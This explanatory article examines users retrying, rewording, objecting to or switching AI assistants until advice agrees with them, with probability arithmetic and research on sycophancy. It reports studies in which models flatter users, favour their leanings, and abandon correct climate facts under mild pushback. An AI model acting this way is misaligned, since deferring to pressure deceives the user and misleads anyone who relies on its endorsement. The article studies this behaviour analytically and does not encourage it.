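# Retrying, rewording and switching AI assistants until the advice agrees

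## Asking an AI again, and when that becomes shopping for advice

People who dislike the advice they get from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can immediately ask again. Suppose a woman with a salaried job in logistics and enough savings to live on for about a year cannot decide whether to resign and open a bakery. She describes her situation to an assistant, which recommends that she keep the job and try selling at weekends first. She regenerates the answer and gets much the same advice. Then she opens a rival assistant, mentions that she has wanted this for ten years, and reads that the timing looks good. She tells her husband only that she asked an AI and it was in favour.

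Her husband has heard one of the three answers. A retry here means any further attempt at the same question, whether by regenerating the answer, rewording the prompt, pushing back in the chat, or switching models. Some people would say that after retries like hers, an assistant's agreement loses most of its value as evidence. Others would say that people mostly ask again because they want to know more, and that she learns more from three answers than from one. Few researchers have measured the behaviour directly, so much of the debate relies on related experiments and arithmetic.

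### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model, the program behind a chat assistant, writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how far the choice may stray from the favourite. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. At a low temperature nearly every draw lands on the likeliest token, while a higher one gives the others more of a chance.

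Each word the model samples becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word near the start can change the whole answer. A reply is more likely to dwell on risk if it opens with "The risk here" than if it opens with "The opportunity here". Models that write out their reasoning before they answer sample the reasoning too.

Cloudscape, Amazon's published guidance for designers of software interfaces, compares regenerating an answer to reshuffling a deck of cards. Both are random, but the comparison could mislead about the odds. Every order of a shuffled deck is equally likely, whereas a model may put nearly all of its probability on answers that reach the same conclusion, so a hundred new answers could all say "keep the job". The relevant number for the bakery is the endorsement rate, which is the probability that an assistant's answer supports the plan the user favours. At an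 endorsement rate of 25%, an average of one new answer in four would back the bakery. A person who reads a single answer cannot tell whether it is typical.

### Four ways to try again

The simplest way to retry is to press a button. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a retry icon under each response, with the option "Try again". Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes a "Regenerate" button that works only on the latest response in a chat. For some prompts, the user can also open other drafts of the answer. Anthropic's *Configure and use styles* mentions retries in Claude alongside message edits. In the design Cloudscape describes, the button resends exactly the same input, so the model gets no sign that the user disliked the first answer.

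Someone comparing two answers needs access to both, but products differ in whether the first answer stays available after a retry. Gemini has arrows for moving between versions. The evidence for ChatGPT consists of conflicting posts on OpenAI's user forum. A reply to ZhurinovBeket in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* said that "Try again" replaces the old response. *Urgent regression* (2026) reported in August that numbered arrows did appear after a retry, but that some page reloads removed them. In *Bring back previous-version toggles after “Try again”*, ChamJohn5 wanted the arrows restored for comparing drafts.

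Rewording a question changes the input. ChatGPT and Gemini let a user edit a sent prompt and get a new answer. In Claude, according to Anthropic, editing an earlier message starts a new branch of the conversation. OpenAI added a separate branching command to ChatGPT in September 2025. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025) described it as a reminder that chatbots have no fixed viewpoint and are "malleable tools you can rewind and redirect". How a new wording affects the quality of the advice depends on what it adds. If the user now says she has eighteen months of savings instead of twelve, that should affect the answer. If she adds that she has longed to make the change for ten years, that is relevant but a weaker reason for different advice, and it also reveals which answer she hopes for.

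She can also push back in the same chat by typing "Are you sure?" or "You're being too negative". The model then receives its earlier answer along with her objection. A typed "try again" also counts as pushing back in the same chat. Cloudscape distinguishes it from the button because the system interprets the words as a new request in context.

The last kind of retry is a change of model. The retry button in Copilot, the assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, lets a user send the same prompt, with the conversation so far, to a different model and compare the responses (GitHub, 2025). Claude users can change models at any point in a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* describes a similar menu. A user can also paste the question into a rival company's assistant, which normally has no record of the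 first exchange. Some changes of model happen without the user asking. When a ChatGPT user reaches the limit for a slower, more thorough setting, the chat may continue with another available model, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains.

None of this takes much time or money. As of October 2026, OpenAI gives users of its Free and Go plans unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. But Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* describes five-hour and weekly limits on most paid plans, which are used up faster by long conversations and high effort settings. Three short questions about a bakery would use little of any of these allowances, while a second consultation with a human adviser would require an appointment and probably a fee.

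### The model's bias and the user's selection

Retries worry people partly because assistants are often criticized for sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Researchers commonly trace it to training that rewards answers people approve of.

The definition is hard to apply. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds five approaches. Some researchers give the model a persona ("I am a 38-year-old PhD candidate") and look for answers that shift to suit it. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it. The other three approaches are to plant misleading keywords in a question, pair an image with a false statement about it, or have a second model judge the answers. Each approach measures a somewhat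 different behaviour. A model that drops a correct answer when challenged may be deferring to the user, or its answers may be unstable, and the "Are you sure?" test does not distinguish between the two. One pair of researchers changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper in 2024. None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, and they recommend the more neutral terms for research that does not measure this.

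The worry about personalisation applies most strongly to advice. An assistant is plainly wrong to change the date of a battle to suit the user, but it may be right to view the bakery more favourably after learning that the woman dreads every Monday, because how much she dislikes her work affects whether leaving is a good idea.

A user shops for advice when she retries after unwelcome answers, stops at the first welcome one, and treats it as the advice she received. This can happen without sycophancy. A model with no bias towards the user will still endorse some bad plans, because it lacks information or because its answers vary by chance, and a user who keeps asking can get one of those endorsements. Sycophancy can also occur without shopping, as when a flattering model approves the woman's bakery plan on the first attempt and she has no reason to ask again. A single message can involve both,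 since "Are you sure?" is a retry and also a standard test for sycophancy.

"Shopping for advice" resembles an older term from company auditing, "opinion shopping", which means looking for an auditor who will accept the accounting treatment that management wants. In the 1980s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was worried enough about the practice to expand what listed companies must disclose when they change auditors.

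### The stopping rule

You can't tell whether someone is shopping for advice by counting the answers they got. Suppose the woman's neighbour faces the same choice and decides beforehand to ask three assistants and weigh their answers. He also gets two answers against resigning and one in favour. He concludes that the advice leans against resigning, perhaps after checking whether the dissenting answer made a point the others missed. He was seeking a second opinion, which means asking again with the intention of weighing all the answers, whichever way they point. The woman has identical transcripts, but she stopped asking because an answer pleased her, and she would have stopped after the first if it had pleased her. She also ignored the two answers against resigning. Stopping at the first "yes" would have done little harm if she had still weighed those two answers against it.

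Intentions are hard to observe, so it helps to have something countable. The retry ratio compares how often a user retries after each kind of answer:

retry ratio = P(retry | the answer disagrees) / P(retry | the answer agrees)

Someone who retries after 30 of every 100 answers that disagree with them and 10 of every 100 that agree has a retry ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means no shopping, however often the person retries, because they are equally likely to ask again whether the answer agrees or disagrees. A ratio above 1 suggests shopping but doesn't prove it. Patients seek second opinions more often after bad news than after good news, and many then weigh both opinions. In some settings, disagreeing answers might also be worse on average, for instance because the assistant misread the question, which would make retrying them sensible.

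Providers' own guidance can lead people to ask again. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* advises users not to treat Claude as their only source of truth and to scrutinise high-stakes advice, which amounts to recommending a second opinion on anything important. DuckDuckGo's *I’m getting odd or inaccurate answers* tells users of Duck.ai, which offers several companies' models, to try a different model if one keeps giving unexpected responses. That is reasonable for factual errors, but a person seeking advice who expects to hear "yes" will find each "no" unexpected, and she could end up shopping for advice by following the instruction.

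### Who gets misled

The woman knows about the answers she set aside. She may persuade herself that the first assistant was too cautious, but she can reread its answer. Her husband cannot correct for answers he never heard about. Neither can a board that receives an AI assessment attached to a proposal, or a court that receives one as an exhibit, and in those settings the person presenting the answer may have an interest in leaving the others out.

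Ordinary sharing features make it easy to leave out other attempts, even unintentionally. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a link to a conversation can cover one response instead of the whole exchange, and DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* describes the same choice. Gemini's temporary chats do not appear among the user's recent chats. Even a link to a full conversation leaves out whatever the user asked another assistant.

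### What a single endorsement is worth

The likelihood ratio is the standard tool for working out how much the husband should change his opinion of the bakery when he hears that an AI approved. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change his opinion.

In this example with invented numbers, an assistant endorses good plans 80% of the time and bad plans 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. Before hearing the answer, the husband gives the bakery a 50% chance of being a good plan, which is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 2.7 to 1, so an endorsement raises the probability to about 73%.

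Counting plans gives the same result. Out of 200 plans, half of them good, the assistant endorses 80 good ones and 30 bad ones, so 80 of its 110 endorsements, or about 73%, are right. It turns down the other 20 good plans and 70 bad ones, so a refusal lowers the probability that a plan is good from 50% to about 22%. If an assistant endorsed 90% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the husband should ignore its approval.

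So one endorsement from a decent assistant is useful evidence, though well short of proof. The 73% also holds only if the husband has heard every answer, and the refusals his wife left out would lower it.

Nobody can look up the 80% and the 30% for a real assistant and a real career decision, because someone would first have to establish which plans were good. Factual answers are easier to check. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, a user can check it on the tax office's website, and if she kept asking until she got a later date, she will discover the mistake when she is fined. But if the woman opens the bakery and it closes after two years, she still does not know whether resigning was a mistake. Her old employer might have cut her post in the meantime, or the bakery might have been a reasonable risk that happened to fail. She cannot see what would have happened if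 she had stayed, a difficulty that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A study that compared many people who resigned with many who stayed, ideally assigned at random, could estimate which choice works out better on average. It could not establish which of her three answers was right, so she may never learn whether asking until she got a "yes" left her worse off.

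## The case that cheap retries make an AI's agreement weak evidence

People who distrust easy retries doubt that the husband's 73% is justified. If his wife would have kept asking until she got approval, then from "the AI was in favour" he learns only that she eventually got it, as people eventually do for a great many bad plans.

### What a yes is worth after hidden retries

Suppose an assistant's endorsement rate for a particular plan is p, and each new answer is a fresh draw. One answer goes against the plan with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so n answers in a row go against it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one endorsement is whatever remains:

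P(at least one yes in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The user needs W tries on average to get a yes. She always makes a first try, and with probability 1 − p it fails and she needs W more on average. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

The assistant in the bakery example endorses a bad plan 30% of the time. A user with a bad plan needs 3.3 tries on average to get a yes, and she has an 83% chance of getting one within five tries. If she paid human advisers $150 a consultation and they endorsed bad plans at the same rate, a yes would cost her $500 on average and probably take weeks of appointments, and many people would give up before getting one.

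Good plans also get a yes, and sooner, so after enough tries a yes hardly distinguishes good plans from bad ones. The table below uses the same 80% and 30% as before and the husband's starting estimate of 50%. It assumes she reports a yes and never mentions the refusals.

| Tries she would make if needed | Chance that a good plan gets a yes | Chance that a bad plan gets a yes | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Probability that the plan is good, given a yes |
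|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 1.88 | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 1.51 | 60% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

The first column counts the tries she was willing to make. She may have got her yes on the first try and stopped. But if her husband knows only that she would have gone on to ten, he has to treat her yes as one that 97% of bad plans would also get. Most of the loss comes early. Two extra tries lower the figure from 73% to 60%, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone retrying fifty times.

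The assistant judges plans as well in the bottom row as in the top one, but most of the information is now in the refusals. A good plan would get five refusals in a row about 3 times in 10,000, and a bad plan about 17 times in 100, so five refusals would be strong evidence that the plan is bad. She has no reason to tell him about the refusals, although even knowing just the number of tries would help him.

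### Where repeating the question stops working

The simple version of the argument goes too far because the table gives every bad plan the same 30%. An assistant might never endorse a plan that leaves the user broke in three months, but might often endorse one whose flaw is harder to see.

Suppose the assistant never endorses one half of the bad plans and endorses the other half 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, so after a single yes, the husband's plan still has a 73% chance of being good. Ten tries will get a yes for practically all of the second half and none of the first. Out of 200 plans, the assistant would then endorse 100 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so an endorsed plan would have about a 67% chance of being good, and that would stay the same even with a thousand tries.

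An assistant could also give the same verdict on a given plan every time, always endorsing the same 80 of 100 good plans and the same 30 of 100 bad ones. Regenerating its answers would then change nothing, and a yes would mean a 73% chance that the plan was good, however often she had asked. So for three assistants with identical records on first answers, a yes after ten hidden tries could mean a 51%, 67% or 73% chance that the plan was good, depending on how much each assistant's answers to a single question vary.

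Rewording the question or switching models can get past this limit, because either may change the endorsement rate. Suppose a new wording raises the rate from zero to 20% for the half of the bad plans that were never endorsed. Ten tries with that wording would then produce at least one yes for 89% of those plans, and the husband would be back at 51%. The case against retries therefore depends more on whether a user can change the answers than on whether they vary at random.

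### How often the same prompt gets a different answer

Researchers have mostly repeated prompts to check that their own results were stable, so they had no stake in finding instability. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice, and 85% of them got the same party both times. The totals for each party barely changed, so the study's conclusions about party bias held. But a voter who disliked the first suggestion would have had about a one in seven chance of getting a different party by asking again.

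We can't tell from two runs what would happen on the tenth. If there were only two parties, for simplicity, at least two different patterns would make the recommendations differ 15% of the time. In one, every voter's answers split about 92 to 8, and a voter who wanted the less likely party would need about 12 tries on average to get it. In the other, 30% of voters get a coin toss and the rest always get the same answer, so most voters could keep asking forever without getting a different one.

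Studies with more runs on each prompt suggest that conclusions are usually stable. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about digital security to five models ten times each. It counted a question as consistently answered if the ten responses were, on average across pairs, more likely to support one another than not. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of the questions consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. This test is lenient because a question could pass with one or two dissenting answers among the ten, and someone who retries until the AI agrees needs only one. The study also found outright contradictions, including some about what the HTTPS padlock protects.

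Models look similarly consistent when making risky choices. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), most models' decisions clustered tightly across 30 repetitions of an identical task, on the same or neighbouring points of the scale. Answers to exam questions are even more consistent. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that models picked the same option in all three runs for 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model.

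Deciding whether to leave a job differs from answering questions about voting, passwords or medical exams, and an open question with no agreed answer could well produce more variation. But these figures suggest that the regenerate button is the least likely of the four ways to retry to change the conclusion. For many questions it would return the same conclusion in different words, and the 67% or 73% cases look more realistic than the 51% one.

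A user can't easily tell whether an AI would give the same recommendation if she asked again. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model may express high confidence in a recommendation and still reverse it when someone samples it again or rewords the question without changing the decision. The paper proposes testing recommendations in these ways to determine how far a user should rely on them. A user who retries until the AI agrees with her runs much the same test, but she discards the conflicting answers that would have warned her the recommendation was unstable.

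### What a new wording can do

People slant their questions toward what they already believe, even before they have seen an answer. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rate their current belief about it, and write the search they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis then rated each search on a scale from health risks to health benefits. The searches tended to lean the same way as the beliefs, with a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

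That leaves open whether the slant affects what people go on to believe. To test this, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposed phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar views on average. Afterwards, their beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase on all six topics tested. The phrase itself did not seem to be the cause, because when 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ detectably.

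Leung and Urminsky found the same effect with a chatbot. They showed 774 people an answer that ChatGPT-3.5 had given to one of two slanted queries. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers explicitly acknowledged the other side. ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a newer model might answer both versions of the question more evenly. The study also measured readers' beliefs, not how often a slanted question turns a "no" into a "yes". But the answers looked balanced, which gave readers little reason to correct for the slant.

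Someone asking for advice has more to reword than someone running a search, because she has to describe herself. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites earlier work in which a language model's financial advice responded to the client's stated appetite for risk about three times as strongly as human advisers' advice did. The paper's own audit covers seven models from five providers. It uses records of real people who answered the same question about risk on two occasions, and measures how much the advice changes when the answer changes. Its premise is that someone whose circumstances have not changed should not receive very different advice.

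The woman with the bakery plan could do the same to herself without lying. She might call herself fairly comfortable with risk after a good weekend and cautious after a bad one. If the advice closely follows such statements, she can change how often the AI endorses her plan by describing herself differently, and she has an honest reason to do so. She might not think of the second attempt as asking again.

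### What an objection can do

In the largest recent test of pushback, commissioned by UNESCO, University College London researchers disputed answers about climate science that 15 AI models had got right. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered straightforward questions correctly around 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly objected. All 15 gave way on some facts, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

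Press accounts disagree about the figure that got the most attention. IBTimes UK reports that, among the answers that changed from right to wrong, eight in ten changed at the first mild objection. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that the models moved away from the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed, which would be far worse. The IBTimes UK version fits the other numbers better. If a mild objection had overturned 80% of the correct answers, accuracy would have dropped by about 70 points. In that version, the first objection lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points, overturning roughly three in ten correct answers.

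Even that may overstate the risk with the assistants most people use. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) notes that the UNESCO report gives no results by model for this experiment and names only two of the 15 models. He ran a small version, with 27 conversations across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He disputed three climate facts in each, first by disagreeing, then by posing as an expert, then by citing invented evidence. None of the three assistants changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini opened every reply by restating that his claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after he said he was a climate scientist.

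A reporter's test in TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini* had a similar result. ChatGPT's answers kept to the scientific consensus but became apologetic when the reporter got emotional and threatened to leave. Two people's conversations can't overturn a study of 15 models, but they do suggest that the average hides large differences between models, so switching could help a user find one that agrees.

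*SPINE* (2026) put models under pressure over many turns and checked their answers every five. It counted a collapse only when a model abandoned a correct position it had first stated. Collapse rates rose with the number of turns for every model tested, and among commercial models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall. The models resisted pressure for something unethical better than pressure to accept a false factual claim. *SPINE* attributes this to training that penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable objective teaches a model to hold on to a fact when a user persists. If that is right, training probably doesn't teach models to hold on to advice such as "keep the job" either.

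Older experiments are less useful than their headline rates suggest. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that several well-known pushback studies had no control in which the model was asked the question again without any objection. A user who keeps retrying gets her yes whether the model defers to her or just wavers, so the missing control barely weakens the general case against retries. But it makes it harder to judge whether objecting works better than regenerating the answer. Answers were mostly stable in the repetition studies, while about a third changed in the climate test. This suggests that pressure has a real effect, though the questions and models were different.

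The answer a user suggests also seems to matter more than her objection. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the two parts of a typical challenge, the disagreement ("I think you are wrong") and the alternative answer that the user names. For short factual questions, the named answer accounted for almost all of the challenge's effect on the AI's answer. The result may not apply to career advice, which is neither short nor factual. If it does, a user who wants the AI to agree that she should quit her job is more likely to succeed by asking "Isn't this the right time to leave?" than "Are you sure?"

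Nearly all of these experiments use facts, and a change of advice is harder to fault than a change of fact. The finding that models drop correct facts when a user merely disagrees shows that an objection can change a model's answer without giving a reason. This seems likely to hold at least as strongly for judgement calls, but that is an inference.

### Picking the model and the prompt

The closest thing to a full measurement of shopping for answers comes from social science, where researchers now use language models to label large collections of text. A researcher might have a model mark thousands of speeches as left-wing or right-wing, then test whether one group's speeches lean further left than another's. The labels vary slightly with the choice of model and prompt.

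Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, asked how far the choice of model and prompt could decide a study's result. They ran 18 models over 37 labelling tasks, collected more than 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses. They then checked what a researcher could have reported by choosing among those models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. For 98.1% of those with a real effect, at least one combination made it disappear.

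The name is a play on p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one passes the threshold for statistical significance. P-hacking follows the same formula as the hidden retries. At the usual threshold, a test of a non-existent effect comes out positive 5% of the time, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Scientists object to this even though each test is sound on its own.

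The study strengthens the argument about retries because it covers switching models and rewording prompts together, not just repeating one prompt on one model. Repetition alone may not overturn a consistent "no", but that limit did not hold for most hypotheses in the study. Baumann and colleagues report that good models and careful prompts did not prevent the problem either. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some configurations. Judgements about what a text means were easier to change than judgements about whether it is a joke, and personal advice seems closer to the first kind.

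The comparison is imperfect because a hypothesis test depends on small differences across thousands of labels, and a slight change in labelling can push a result across the threshold. Advice about a bakery is a single answer, and if a model's answers are strongly against the plan, they may not be near any threshold. The 94.4% also applies to someone who tries everything. A person with three assistants on her phone has fewer combinations to try, and if the models share the same errors, switching between them will help her less than their number suggests.

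### The Krafton earnout

In one well-documented case, a powerful user got round an unwelcome answer, though not in a way that the arithmetic covers. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout of up to $250 million, a further payment that depended on how the business performed after the sale. By May 2025, Krafton's own forecasts showed that the release of *Subnautica 2* could trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had overpaid and began looking for ways to avoid the payment, including dismissing the studio's leaders.

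*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a 2026 decision by Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery, recounts what happened next. On 2 June, Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned Kim that dismissing the leaders for cause would probably leave the earnout payable and expose the company to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which responded that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about the contract. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force, named Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

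A few days later Kim asked ChatGPT how to proceed if Krafton failed to reach a deal with the studio on the earnout. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which included securing the rights to publish the game on the online store Steam and preparing materials for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the following month. On 1 July it dismissed the three leaders. Park had warned about a lawsuit, and in March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill.

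The record doesn't show that Kim kept asking ChatGPT until it agreed with him. The later request was a different question, and Will's account doesn't mention ChatGPT retracting its answer that the earnout would be hard to cancel. Kim's message to Park reads "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out", which could mean that he had received other answers before. He admitted at trial that he had deleted that chat with ChatGPT, so we don't know how many times he asked or what words he used.

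He did, however, turn to another adviser after an unwelcome answer, and then switch from asking whether something could be done to asking what to do if negotiation failed. That second change makes further retries unnecessary, because an assistant that advises against a plan will often still help carry out part of it, and the resulting document can look like support. Kim sent the strategy to a colleague, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. A reader who saw only those pages might not have guessed that the same chatbot had been discouraging about cancelling the earnout.

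### Whether people do it

This evidence shows that shopping for advice would work, at least for someone willing to reword, argue or switch, but not that people do it. In the climate experiment, researchers objected because their procedure required it. Illingworth and the TechRadar reporter were testing the assistants and did not want to believe the false claims they typed. Baumann and colleagues worked out which wrong conclusions a researcher could reach, but did not observe researchers seeking them.

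Leung and Urminsky came closest to watching ordinary behaviour, and their results give this case mixed support. Their participants slanted their own searches, but only 8% of those asked about a food or drink, and 11% in a second study of the same kind, said they had written the search to confirm what they believed. The slant remained when the researchers left those people out, though others may not have known their own motives or may have preferred not to admit them. Each participant wrote only one search, so the results can't show whether they would have tried again after an answer they disliked or stopped at the first one they liked.

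How much the husband should discount an endorsement depends on how many people retry. With the simplest assistant, the one with 80% and 30%, suppose one person in ten would ask up to five times and report only a yes, while the others ask once. An endorsement from someone he knows nothing else about then still puts the plan at 70%. If half of them would retry, the figure is 61%, and the answers of people who asked only once are discounted too. If all of them would, it is the 55% in the table. None of these studies measured that share, so he can't tell from them whether to take three points off the 73% or eighteen.

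## The case that asking again informs people and is seldom a search for agreement

Those who would take off three points or fewer argue that most retries have nothing to do with an unwelcome answer. They can add that someone who asks again after a "no" has still learned something from reading it.

### What the person asking can learn

The woman with the bakery plan got two answers against it and then one in favour. Suppose again that the assistant endorses 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and that each answer is a fresh draw. A good plan would produce that sequence 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and a bad plan 14.7% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio is 3.2 / 14.7, or about 0.22, which lowers a starting estimate of 50% that the plan is good to about 18%.

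Her neighbour, who decided beforehand to ask three times, would also arrive at 18% from the same three answers. Her own habit of stopping at the first "yes" does not change the calculation, because after those answers she would have stopped whether the plan was good or bad.

Hidden retries mislead her husband, but the woman herself has better evidence than she had after one answer. The 18% implies too much certainty if the three answers share the same errors. She gets no benefit if she dismisses the refusals, but retrying doesn't force her to dismiss them. To benefit from retrying, people have to take in the unwelcome parts of an assistant's answers, especially when the assistant is inclined to agree with them.

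### Thirty small decisions with a chatbot

The main evidence that people take in the answers they get comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty that covers much of behavioural economics. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Most involved real payments.

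Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Every participant went through all three conditions several times. The sycophantic assistant differed only in having an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat began with a ready-made message stating which way the participant leaned, and participants edited it in only about 14% of chats.

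To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up and had another model mark which ones the assistant raised. Human raters who checked a sample of the chats largely agreed with the model. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and on average 62% of its arguments supported the participant's side. With the added instruction, those figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

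### How the choices moved

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). After a chat with the ordinary assistant, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations narrower, a reduction of about a fifth, whereas it should have been wider if agreeable advice entrenches people. Each group had moved about 0.1 standard deviations away from its initial leaning.

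This could happen if people have already thought of most arguments for what they want to do. A woman who hopes to open a bakery learns little from hearing that she would enjoy it. But if she also learns from the same, mostly encouraging answer that most of her savings would go on equipment, she may become more cautious. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation, and suggest that people may also discount flattery when they expect it.

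After chats with the more sycophantic assistant, the gap between people's choices was about the same as with no chat. The added sycophancy had cancelled the narrowing but had not widened the gap.

A chat with the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on the seven decisions with correct answers, which is the clearest sign that people learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that people felt surer of their decisions after a chat, but this is weaker evidence because the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty even more on the decisions without a correct answer. It also made people more confident that their initial leaning was right, although their choices didn't change detectably.

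Another possible explanation is that chats made people's choices more erratic. When nearly everyone who leans towards "yes" chooses "yes", random changes of mind can only add "no" choices, which narrows the gap without anyone learning anything. This risk is greatest for the three decisions that offered only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' stated certainty, the narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations. The smaller figure is probably safer, but it is still clearly different from zero, and noise would not explain why errors went down.

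### What researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, recruited through mailing lists in experimental economics, decision research and human-computer interaction, to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary assistant to be sycophantic. But 82% also expected it to push people's choices further apart, and only 10% predicted that it would bring those choices closer together by at least as much as it did.

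Most of the researchers who predicted that the gap would narrow expected sycophancy to backfire, so that the most flattering assistant would narrow it most, but the experiment found the reverse. Only six of the 249 predicted both that a sycophantic assistant would bring choices closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

The researchers correctly predicted that the assistant would favour the user's side, but most were wrong about what users would do next. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring the effect of advice from its wording. Their mistake doesn't undermine the arithmetic of hidden retries, which does not depend on sycophancy.

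### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

The narrowing would matter less if the experiment had used an unusually restrained assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant. Sycophancy had not clearly increased among models released since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies to short messages, so it doesn't show how the models behave when a user keeps objecting.

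Participants didn't seem to want more flattery or agreement than they were already getting. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, compared with an overall rate of about 65% for requesting the same chatbot. These differences are tiny, and the last could fairly easily be due to chance. In some other studies, users preferred the more agreeable assistant.

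The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the chat seemed to widen the gap. On the more cautious measure, the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations for moral decisions and 0.16 for the rest, but the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. The experiment found no kind of decision for which the ordinary assistant widened the gap on average.

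The gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. This counts against the worry that heavy users are the easiest to flatter into a bad decision, although people who choose to use AI often may differ in other ways. Participants were also keener to discuss complex decisions and those with a correct answer than moral ones, which suggests that many of them wanted help more than approval.

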